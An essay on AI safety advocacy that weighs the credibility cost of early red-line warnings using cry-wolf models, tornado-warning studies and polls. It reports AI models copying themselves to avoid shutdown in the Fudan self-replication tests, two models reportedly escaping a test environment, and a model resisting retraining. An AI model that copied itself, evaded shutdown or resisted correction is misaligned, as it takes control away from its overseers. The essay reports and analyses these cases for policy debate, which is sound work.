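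The second part fits Lemoine's own case rather poorly, because people could raise the question of AI consciousness again, and senior people now argue about it in public. *Блейка Лемуан попереджав людство, що ШІ може бути свідомим* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on The Washington Post, reports that by July 2026 Google and Anthropic were openly studying whether AI could be conscious. In the article, Lucius Caviola, a Cambridge professor, recalled that everyone had thought Lemoine crazy. An online guide that Caviola helped compile now lists at least 46 organisations working on the subject. In September Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, accused Anthropic of training its model Claude to believe that it is conscious and has rights, according to *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* (Yildirim, 2026).

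Lemoine's claim took about four years to become respectable again. If a warning about loss of control took as long, AI systems could be far more capable by then. Experts on the brain also remain generally sceptical that present models are conscious, so Lemoine's claim has become a research topic but not an accepted danger.

Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks groups normally escape danger through accumulating evidence, growing discussion and "brave people calling the problem early". If so, an early warning can help a later one even when most listeners reject it, and an advocate who waits for certainty leaves others to bear the embarrassment of speaking up early.

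Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a bright red line will ever appear, and say that governments can act on ordinary warnings immediately. They think waiting until the evidence is unambiguous would throw away most of the remaining hope. An advocate who cites the Lemoine effect as a reason to wait is therefore going against their advice, even while accepting their account of the problem.

### If the danger is slow to arrive

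In 2023, after leading scientists and company heads began warning of human extinction, some people who shared their concern worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, by 2028 the public would have seen many benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. Politicians who had spoken up would look silly, and would then be harder to persuade just as the risk became acute.

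This worry is about apparent false alarms, while Manheim's is about ignored warnings. The proposed remedy was also milder than silence, since advocates would still say plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive and that preparation has to start early because it takes a long time. One objection was that AI would keep doing impressive things even if progress were slow, so few people would look back on the warnings as foolish. Another participant replied that impressive but seemingly harmless systems would make people less willing to believe in the risk.

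A version of the backlash came within about two years. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and two White House advisers on AI, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, soon declared the doomers wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, most of whom said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before. Stuart Russell told the interviewer that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". The episode suggests that one disappointing product is enough for critics to declare victory, even without a failed prediction. But the debate continued, and Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" thirteen months after GPT-5, in the days after Coxon's resignation.

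### Two hard cases for a high line

When Manheim asked which red lines would be left to enforce by the end of 2026, one commenter suggested limits on recursive self-improvement, AGI and superintelligence. An advocate who holds back now is presumably saving credibility for these lines, but AI could cross them before the advocate has any chance to use that credibility.

An advocate might hold back for a line against AI that conducts AI research without human direction. A developer would probably cross that line internally first, by using the model for the company's research before selling it. Outsiders wouldn't know, so the advocate would still have everyone's trust but no occasion to use it. If the news came out months later, the company could add that the system had been running all that time without trouble, and the high line would then have been crossed without incident too.

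Even a company that publishes its reasoning may give outsiders little evidence by which to judge its decisions. In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating AI research. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, and five thought it likely or already possible. Anthropic then questioned the five again and reported that none of them still held that view. Its description of the procedure allowed a commenter on *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* to point out that it had not questioned the eleven again.

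Employees sometimes make internal events public. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Advocates can't rely on employees to speak up, and a legal duty to report or a right of inspection would be safer. But they would have to win such a rule before AI systems reached the line and explain what inspectors should look for, which would use up some of their credibility early.

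The other hard case is a line that AI reaches only when nobody can stop the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. They also argue that weaker systems would not necessarily cause proportionate damage along the way, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, the third premise fails for this line, because drawing it would not help prevent the worst harm, however much people trust the advocate who drew it.

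Setting the line somewhat lower may not help much. At a four-month doubling time, a line at half the dangerous level leaves only four months to respond, and there is little sign that any government can act that fast.

Waiting is easier to defend when the harm comes in separate episodes. After a first AI-assisted chemical attack, governments could still act to prevent a second, and a trusted advocate might help persuade them. But the harm from waiting would fall on the people killed in the first attack.

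## How the chance of harm and the cost of false alarms set the right height

Whether Manheim or von Wendt is right about ignored red lines depends on how likely the harm is, how much trust is lost when a crossing is ignored, and how likely anyone is to respond. Two small calculations illustrate how much each factor matters. Their numbers are invented and are not estimates about AI.

### What a listener learns from a quiet crossing

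Suppose an advocate announces a red line, AI systems cross it, and nothing bad happens. A listener who knew nothing about the advocate had given even odds to two possibilities. If the advocate is reliable, harm follows half of the crossings the advocate warns about. If the advocate is an alarmist, harm follows only 2% of them. A quiet crossing is therefore 50% likely with a reliable advocate and 98% likely with an alarmist. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the listener's belief that the advocate is reliable falls from 50% to 34%:

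(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.25 / 0.74 = 34%

After a second quiet crossing, the listener repeats the step, starting from 34%:

(0.34 × 0.5) / (0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.98) = 0.17 / 0.82 = 21%

This listener isn't being unfair. Someone who expected harm half the time and saw none twice should trust the advocate less.

Now suppose a reliable advocate would have said beforehand that harm was only 5% likely at this line. A quiet crossing is then 95% likely with a reliable advocate, and the listener learns almost nothing from it:

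(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.475 / 0.965 = 49%

About 22 quiet crossings would do as much damage as a single one did before. This helps advocates who draw a low line in order to gain lead time, since they expect the crossing to be quiet. Listeners who know that have little reason to lose trust, but those who took the line as a forecast of imminent harm have a good reason.

But by the same arithmetic, alarmists could also say "5%" every time and go undetected for years. Grace, who has argued that early warnings help groups escape danger, writes in the blog post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* that warnings about unlikely disasters mostly don't come true even when the warner is right, so it is hard to know how much credit to take away. Grace would score warners on long records of predictions, and objects to the usual treatment of a single unfulfilled warning as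 a disgrace. Several people had asked whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. Grace knew of nobody who had, but thinks that people who rush to deny it wrongly accept that even one such warning would be shameful.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of harm is the same at every crossing, but the danger from AI presumably grows with its abilities. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of worries that a US president might have dementia. People reasonably raise the possibility long before it comes true, and the essay admits that several false alarms gave its writer a false sense of security. A listener who expects the danger to grow should learn less about later red lines from an early quiet crossing than the 34% suggests.

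### When a warning is worth giving

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss (staying silent about a real danger), and *p* the chance that the danger is real. On average, a warning costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and silence costs *p* × *M*. Warning is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when:

*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Grace's post gives an example with the same ratio, in which losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, so it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack.

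*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as pain and coughing, so often overreact. If running from a lion uses 100 calories and a lion attack means a loss of 10,000, it is worth running from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. The 1% is 100 divided by 10,000, because the runner uses the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. This is the same rule as the formula above if *M* is the loss from an attack minus the calories used in running.

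Nesse's principle is a special case of signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and drives to work if it looks like rain, but otherwise cycles. The sky can look the same before rain as before dry weather, so the commuter will sometimes drive on a dry day (a false alarm) or cycle in the rain (a miss). The commuter needs to decide how dark the sky must look before taking the car. This threshold is what *Beyond detection rate* calls a decision criterion, the strength of evidence at which to say that the signal is present.

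A red line on AI capabilities is a criterion of this kind. It belongs at the lowest capability at which the chance of harm exceeds the probability the formula gives. Lowering the line reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Better tests can reduce both by distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones more reliably. In the zone of ambiguity, the test results of dangerous and harmless models overlap heavily, so an advocate may gain more from a better test than from moving the line.

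### Adding the cost of lost trust

A threshold of 1% would justify many warnings, but it is right only if a false alarm does no harm beyond the wasted effort of responding. Suppose each false alarm also lowers the chance that people heed a later real warning by 5 percentage points, and there is a 50% chance that a later real danger comes. The expected loss from ignored warnings is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so *F* rises from 1 to 3.5. If each false alarm lowers that chance by 40 points instead, the loss is 20 and *F* rises to 21.

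| Assumption | *M* | *F* | Warn if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms cost no trust | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Each false alarm costs 5 points | 100 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 3.4% |
| Each false alarm costs 40 points | 100 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 17% |
| Each costs 5 points, and people heed one warning in ten | 10 | 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6 | 21% |

In the last row, people ignore nine warnings out of ten. A warning prevents only a tenth as much harm on average, so *M* falls to 10. A false alarm wastes a tenth as much effort, so its direct cost falls to 0.1, but the loss of trust stays at 2.5. An advocate whom few people listen to therefore needs a far higher chance of harm to justify a warning, even though each false alarm loses only 5 points.

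Whether to draw a low line therefore depends on how much trust is lost after a quiet crossing and how likely a response is. Researchers have measured the loss of trust for weather warnings, with conflicting results. Both facts matter however large the stakes are, because if the later danger is just as big, the harm from lost trust grows at the same rate. Without that loss, a big enough catastrophe would justify a warning at any probability. With a loss of 5 points, the threshold never falls below about 2.4%, however large *M* becomes.

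A higher threshold also delays the warning. Suppose the chance of harm doubles whenever AI capability doubles, and capability doubles every four months. Raising the threshold from 1% to 3.4% then delays the warning by about seven months, and raising it from 1% to 21% by almost a year and a half. The formula assumes a late warning is as useful as an early one, so it makes high thresholds look better than they are.

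The two calculations can be combined. If people's willingness to heed an advocate equals their belief that the advocate is reliable, the fall from 50% to 34% reduces that willingness by 16 points and raises the threshold to about 8%. For the advocate who said 5% beforehand, the loss is less than one point and the threshold stays near 1.4%. But people may respond less to this advocate, since a 5% chance sounds less urgent.

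False alarms might even increase the response to later warnings. *Should we cry “wolf”?*, a short post that compares present AI to a wolf the size of a chihuahua, suggests that villagers who respond to a small wolf get practice at responding. If a false alarm raised the chance of a later response by two percentage points, that gain would cancel its direct cost, and even a tiny chance of harm would justify a warning. The post also gives the opposite argument, that villagers who hear "wolf" expect a big one and may decide that the people who called them are liars.

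### How forecasters might allow for distrust

Meteorologists have studied a similar problem. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour to protect three sheep worth $600 in total, each call costs $60, so the boy should call them whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. At that threshold, as many as nine calls in ten could be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

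They then let the response depend on the threshold. In the simplest version, the percentage of people who respond equals the threshold, so 10% of people respond if forecasters warn at a 10% chance. If forecasts of every probability are equally common and responding costs very little, warning at a threshold *t* prevents a share *t*(1 − *t*²) of the losses. That is about 10% at a threshold of 10% and about 38% at the best threshold, 58%. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time. In a case where the ordinary rule gives a threshold of 1%, the best threshold was about 30% when people were only moderately intolerant of false alarms, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half.

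This seems to support waiting strongly only under some assumptions. Where people respond only to near-certain warnings and near-certain forecasts are rare, raising the threshold saved less than 5%. AI may be closer to this case. If Yudkowsky is right that the evidence will remain disputable until very near the end, an advocate who waits for near-certainty will hardly ever get to warn anyone. The 58% also depends on a curve that Roulston and Smith assumed, and they note that the real relation between thresholds and responses is poorly understood.

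Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a society whose trust in its forecasters rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. How well people prepare depends equally on that trust and on their memory of past floods. Even when responding to a warning cost nothing, forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold for issuing one, because false alarms left people less prepared for the next flood.

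The choice of warning threshold mattered more where high levees made floods rare, because people forgot past floods and forecasters had few chances to regain trust. Advocates who warn of an AI catastrophe are in an even harder position, because no such catastrophe has yet proved them right. In the simulation, however, failing to warn before a disaster also reduced trust, and the best threshold depended on whether people reacted more harshly to missed disasters or to false alarms. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not fully support their model of trust.

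### Who is listening, and what they can check

The 21% threshold for an advocate whom few people heed assumes that later warnings will get a better hearing. If people will always ignore nine warnings in ten, the advocate has less trust to lose. A false alarm that causes a loss of 5 points when everyone listens might then cause a loss of only half a point, and the threshold falls back to 3.4%. Manheim's advice to hold back is therefore much stronger if advocates can expect a more receptive government or clearer evidence later.

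*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models a game between an authority that can order an evacuation and a person who can obey or stay. The authority pays a fixed cost to give the order, such as the cost of calling out the police, even if nobody leaves. With the costs in the paper's example, if the chance that the person obeys falls from certainty to one in ten, the threat must be 2.5 times as likely to justify an order. An advocate's loss of trust works like that fixed cost, because it can happen even if nobody acts on the warning.

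In the same game, people begin to disobey when leaving is a greater burden to them, relative to what they could lose, than it is to the authority. They know the authority would like them to leave even on weak evidence, so they obey only some of the time. A commenter on Grace's post described the same problem among shepherds. A shepherd who raises the alarm may think a wolf a hundred times worse than a false alarm, while the neighbours think it only ten times worse. The shepherd may still think a twentieth false alarm worthwhile when the neighbours have already stopped coming. Companies and governments that would bear the cost of a pause in AI development are like those neighbours, and a single red line can't suit them and the advocate's supporters equally well. Rigos and colleagues conclude that more accurate detection is the best remedy. Making orders more burdensome to give would also restore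 obedience, since people would know that nobody gives them lightly, but it is wasteful.

Other people's predictions also affect advocates' reputations. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) treats recent warnings of extinction from Anthropic researchers as self-promotion disguised as self-criticism. Jones compares them to Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten. Pull the Plug also gives its own warnings about AI. If listeners judge everyone who gives warnings together, as Jones does, an advocate preserves very little trust by staying silent.

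All of this assumes that listeners know when AI systems have crossed a line and can tell whether harm followed. They may not know about a crossing that happens inside a company. One commenter on Grace's post suggested that an advocate could avoid embarrassment by giving no date or measurable limit, but another replied that people would then regard the advocate as useless and never begin to trust them. If developers respond to a warning in time to prevent the harm, the crossing also looks the same as a false alarm to anyone who doesn't know what they did.

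## Whether unheeded warnings cost public trust

Researchers have measured the harm from false alarms almost entirely by studying weather warnings. Tornado warnings are a good test because US forecasters issue many of them, and about three quarters expire without a tornado touching down in the warned area. If false alarms make people stop listening, the effect should show up in how they respond to tornado warnings.

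### Deaths, shelter and trust

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. The ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The paper found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratio varies between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

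Those effects are large, but the evidence is indirect. Casualty figures don't show whether the victims heard a warning, or whether they stayed put because earlier warnings had been wrong.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse. If AI warnings worked the same way, raising or lowering a red line would gain little. The National Weather Service later concentrated on reducing false alarms, and average lead time fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The Alabama forecaster James Spann thought fewer false alarms were worth a little lost lead time.

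In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They asked people what they had done and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio. They estimated that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

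Yet most of these people had hardly noticed the false alarms. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Neither this rating nor trust in local forecasters predicted what people did. People in counties with many false alarms sheltered less, but it is hard to attribute this to a loss of trust. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Only 11% of the households they contacted gave an interview, and women and older people were overrepresented.

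A larger survey found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States online. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action, even though about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm. Those who believed false alarms were common were actually more likely to say they had acted.

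Both surveys rely on what people remembered doing. Lim and colleagues describe research by Ripberger and others that is further removed from behaviour because it relies on what people said they would do. It found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's stated intention to respond next time. Trainor and colleagues note that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

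### Salting the roads

None of these researchers could control how many false alarms people experienced. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) did so in a laboratory. After exclusions, the analysis covered 354 University of Washington students, who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The money was imaginary, apart from small cash prizes.

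A computer aid advised the students each night, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salt. A compliance score of 1 means the advice did not change what people did.

| Aid recommends salt from a freezing chance of | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Stated trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
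| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The aid that recommended salt at 10% raised nine more false alarms than the one at 20%, and people trusted and followed it less. LeClerc and Joslyn later published the experiment as a journal article, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, they called it the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions and described the effect as moderate.

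Even "moderate" may overstate the effect. Compliance fell by about 9% over nine extra false alarms, or roughly 1% for each. In the earlier calculation, a loss of five points with each false alarm raised the minimum chance of harm that justifies a warning from 1% to 3.4%. A loss of one point would raise it to only about 1.5%. An experiment with hypothetical road-salting decisions can't show which figure applies to AI, but it doesn't support the very large losses that would make silence the better policy.

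The bottom row should worry anyone who plans to hold back warnings. The aid that warned least had the highest trust rating of the four, but its advice had no more influence than no advice at all. Asking only about trust would have made it look the most successful. It had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, which may be why people stopped relying on it.

Telling people the chance of freezing helped more than cutting false alarms. With the aid's threshold at 20%, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms, without giving the probability, made no detectable difference. But in LeClerc's related experiments, people who saw a freezing chance of around 20% salted less often than people who saw only a forecast temperature, even though salting was the better choice. Advocates who think a 5% chance of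 catastrophe is enough to justify action may therefore find that stating the probability makes people less likely to act.

### Why AI is harder to judge

People who shelter from a tornado learn within the hour whether it came, but it may take years to learn whether a warning about an AI red line was right. When AI systems cross the line and nothing visible follows, critics can call the warning a false alarm and advocates can call it unheeded. If the danger has not arrived yet, both will have evidence for their view in the meantime.

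People disagree about what a false alarm is, even though the weather service has an official definition. When Trainor and colleagues asked what the term meant, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. People would probably disagree at least as much about a laboratory test in which a model copied its own files.

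None of these researchers measured the effect of warnings that people in power ignore, which is Manheim's concern. Someone who hears a tornado siren can take shelter, but someone who hears that AI can help build a weapon can do little beyond voting or signing a petition. If people in power ignore the warning, that person might become cynical about governments but still trust the advocate, or might come to see the whole subject as hopeless, and the tornado research doesn't show which is more likely.

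Floods and bushfires are a slightly closer match, because authorities may have to repeat warnings for a long time without a flood or fire occurring. *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes how officials may then be tempted to play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry that the public will tire of warnings. Belief in a cry-wolf effect can therefore leave people less time to prepare, whether or not the effect is real.

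The Y2K bug shows how a warning can look like a false alarm because people heeded it. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored dates with two-digit years, and governments spent billions. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people now remember the episode as a panic.

### The search for failed predictions

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

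A writer who shared the advocates' worries doubted this and looked for specific predictions that events had proved wrong. The writer first checked public accusations of alarmism, including ones in Forbes and on a technology podcast, and found that none cited such a prediction. The best-known warnings of 2023 did not contain one either. The open letter asking for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and Yudkowsky's article in Time gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted AI smarter than humans within five to 20 years, but that cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

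The writer then asked on Twitter for examples. Several people replied, but none gave a prediction that met the test. One person cited OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model, but the company had been worried about misinformation and similar misuse. Another accused a protest group of once saying that fairly small models risked causing extinction and then removing the claim from its website, but the writer could not confirm this. The most solid example was a nonprofit's proposal for strict rules on models above a computing threshold that some released models had already passed.

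The writer did not count this as a failed prediction, since a proposed rule is not a forecast, but conceded that unrealistically low thresholds contribute to a cry-wolf effect. A commenter added that most of the low thresholds people complain about were for measures such as legal liability, not bans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has mocked people who mistake a precaution for a false alarm. He imagines a villager who sees no wolves, hears a proposal to post a boy to watch for them, and tells everyone to stop crying wolf.

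The search has limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer. A hostile researcher with a paid assistant might have found more. The strict test also excluded most of what people mean by alarmism, such as a frightening tone or a hint that the end is near.

Roose was describing how listeners react, whether or not they have good reason, so even a perfect search would not have answered him. The search is better evidence about whether the movement is being judged fairly. It suggests that people who accuse the whole movement of a string of failed predictions should have to give examples.

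The writer accepted that this defence will fail if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, and that it will then be fair to say the movement cried wolf. Another participant in these debates doubted that even this would end the movement, since campaigners against nuclear war and climate change have held public attention for decades without their worst predictions coming true. But the participant admitted this was a casual impression, and movements that lasted are easier to recall than those that lost their audience.

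### What the polls rule out

Americans are still worried about AI, which suggests that quiet crossings of red lines have not seriously damaged belief in its dangers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

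The wording of a question can change such figures a good deal, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI, though the proportions differed. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

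In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in the survey Roser used. On this measure, concern has neither fallen nor grown much since 2023, while AI systems passed one proposed line after another. The crossings therefore don't seem to have alarmed many people who weren't already worried. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which used different questions, reports a rapid recent increase in concern.

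The complacency that some advocates feared in 2023 has not appeared in the United States so far. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans are using AI more than ever and still view it negatively.

Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Advocates who want an international agreement can't assume that people in other countries share Americans' worries.

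These polls are good evidence that concern about AI has not generally collapsed, but poor evidence about trust in advocates. People may dislike AI because of jobs, data centres or schoolwork without having heard of any red lines. Someone can think both that AI is moving too fast and that people who warn of extinction are cranks. Ignored warnings might even have reduced concern while something else raised it by the same amount, and the polls would not show either effect.

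An experiment could separate these causes, but there appears to be no published survey experiment on repeated AI warnings. Researchers could randomly choose some people to read about earlier lines that AI systems had crossed, then give everyone the same new warning. To distinguish false alarms from unheeded warnings, they could tell some of those readers that the danger had not appeared and others that governments had ignored it. They could then ask whether people trust the new warning or, better, offer them a petition to sign. If about half would normally sign, detecting a fall of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 people in each group. That would be a modest expense, and much of the argument between Manheim and von Wendt depends on the result.

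### Whose trust is at stake

The search for failed predictions led to an argument about which listeners matter. The writer wanted advocates to be open about their uncertainty, because losing credibility over a wrong forecast seemed worse than losing urgency. One commenter replied that hedged language rarely gets urgent political action, and that overconfidence loses advocates credibility only with technical people, while the public and policymakers are "the people that matter now". The commenter put the chance of catastrophe at about 90% and thought that many people shrug at a 10% risk of extinction, so an advocate who believes the risk is 90% should say so.

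The commenter is probably right that the general public doesn't carefully track how often warnings prove wrong. Most people in tornado country misjudged how often their own sirens were wrong, and a crossed red line mentioned in an AI company's test report is much easier to miss than a siren. But the laboratory evidence doesn't favour unqualified warnings. In another experiment on forecasts, flat instructions to take precautions worked less well than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more prone to the cry-wolf effect. A forecast that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of both.

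Technical experts are more likely to notice exaggeration and to mind it. The discussion included a dispute over a popular Twitter account's report of an experiment in which an AI model had resisted retraining. One of the experiment's researchers complained that the account had implied the model was caught trying to escape in the wild. Another commenter thought the report was a fair summary, almost in the researcher's own words. A third said that leaving out the experimental set-up was like drugging a man until he turned violent and then announcing that he had tried to kill someone. Few ordinary readers would have followed the dispute, but some of the experts used it to decide whether the account deserved any trust.

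Journalists can damage public trust more than their numbers suggest, because other people learn from them whether a warning has failed. Roose described a crying-wolf problem to a large audience without relying on a failed prediction, and other critics repeated the charge without citing one. Even if an advocate says in advance that the crossing of a red line will probably be quiet, a reporter may well leave that out.

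Officials have their own reasons to remember or forget a warning. The White House advisers who declared the doomers wrong after GPT-5 already opposed much of what advocates wanted, and a red line crossed without incident gives such people a convenient argument. Public worry puts only limited pressure on officials. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a politician who ignores the issue may not lose many votes to the other party. Worry also differs by party, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans telling YouGov that the risks of AI are very serious.

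The main weakness in the commenter's argument is that these audiences also influence one another. Few ministers or members of Congress have the expertise to judge a claim about self-replicating models, so they ask someone technical. An advocate who has lost the experts' trust by exaggerating a red-line crossing may keep the public's sympathy and still fail to persuade the politicians.

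## What happened when AI systems reached lines drawn by outsiders

Five lines drawn by people outside AI companies are documented well enough to show who drew them, who disputed the crossing and what followed. Four concern AI systems: a computing threshold, self-replication, independent action online and loss of control. The fifth is the deadline that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set for governments. Polls can show that concern about AI has survived so far, but not what happened each time AI systems crossed a line. Thresholds that companies set for themselves have a different history, because a company has at least promised to act when its model reaches one.

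### A threshold that existing models had already passed

The Future Society, the nonprofit that later helped launch the Global Call, proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2023. Its Type II class covered models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations. The number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, roughly measures the computing power used to train a model. Developers of Type II models would need outside audits and strict security, and would have to promise to pause work on a model, or withdraw it, if they could not prove it "absolutely trustworthy".

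Larger models were already public. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or word fragment) of its training text. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about two trillion tokens, so its training took roughly:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

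Meta's Llama 2 reached more than eight times the lower limit of the class, which OpenAI's GPT-3 had already passed in 2020. Meta could not withdraw Llama 2 from everyone who had already saved a copy, so the strictest part of the proposal could never have worked for that model.

The proposal had little visible effect on developers. The EU's AI Act did adopt a computing threshold, but at 10^25 operations it is a hundred times higher than the proposed one, and it triggers duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting rather than a demand for proof. So governments will accept a line of this kind if it covers only the largest models and requires something developers can do.

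The lower number can reasonably be defended because training methods improve. A model trained with 10^23 operations is more capable each year, so a threshold that caught fairly harmless models in 2023 could catch more worrying ones later. But people judged the line by the models it covered at the time. This proposal turned up in the search for the safety movement's failed predictions. It did not slow any known model, but it gave critics an example of alarmism.

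### Self-replication

The Beijing statement of March 2024 ruled out AI systems that copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Nine months later, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two systems had done so.

Pan and colleagues used two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. With only ten trials for each model, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 81%, but even one success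 shows that the system could do it. In further tests, the systems copied themselves to avoid being shut down, and made copies that went on to make more copies. The team pointed out that OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of self-replication risk for models more capable than these two.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was the event the Beijing scientists feared. The model could reach its own files, and nobody was guarding them. Copying a folder and starting a program are routine tasks for a system administrator, while a system escaping from a company would have to get past the company's security, find another machine powerful enough to run on, and pay for it or steal access. The systems also copied themselves because researchers had told them to.

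The last objection shows that the Beijing wording is ambiguous. The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they did not assist. If the rule requires both approval and assistance, the systems showed that they could break it, but if only approval matters, the experiment did not test the rule. The paper's title is therefore defensible under the first interpretation, but people who saw only the title could easily have imagined something much more alarming.

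Manheim used the online debate about the paper as an example of what usually happens. Participants soon argued about whether the result counted and which definition should apply, and hardly discussed what should change. The paper led to no known restriction on either model.

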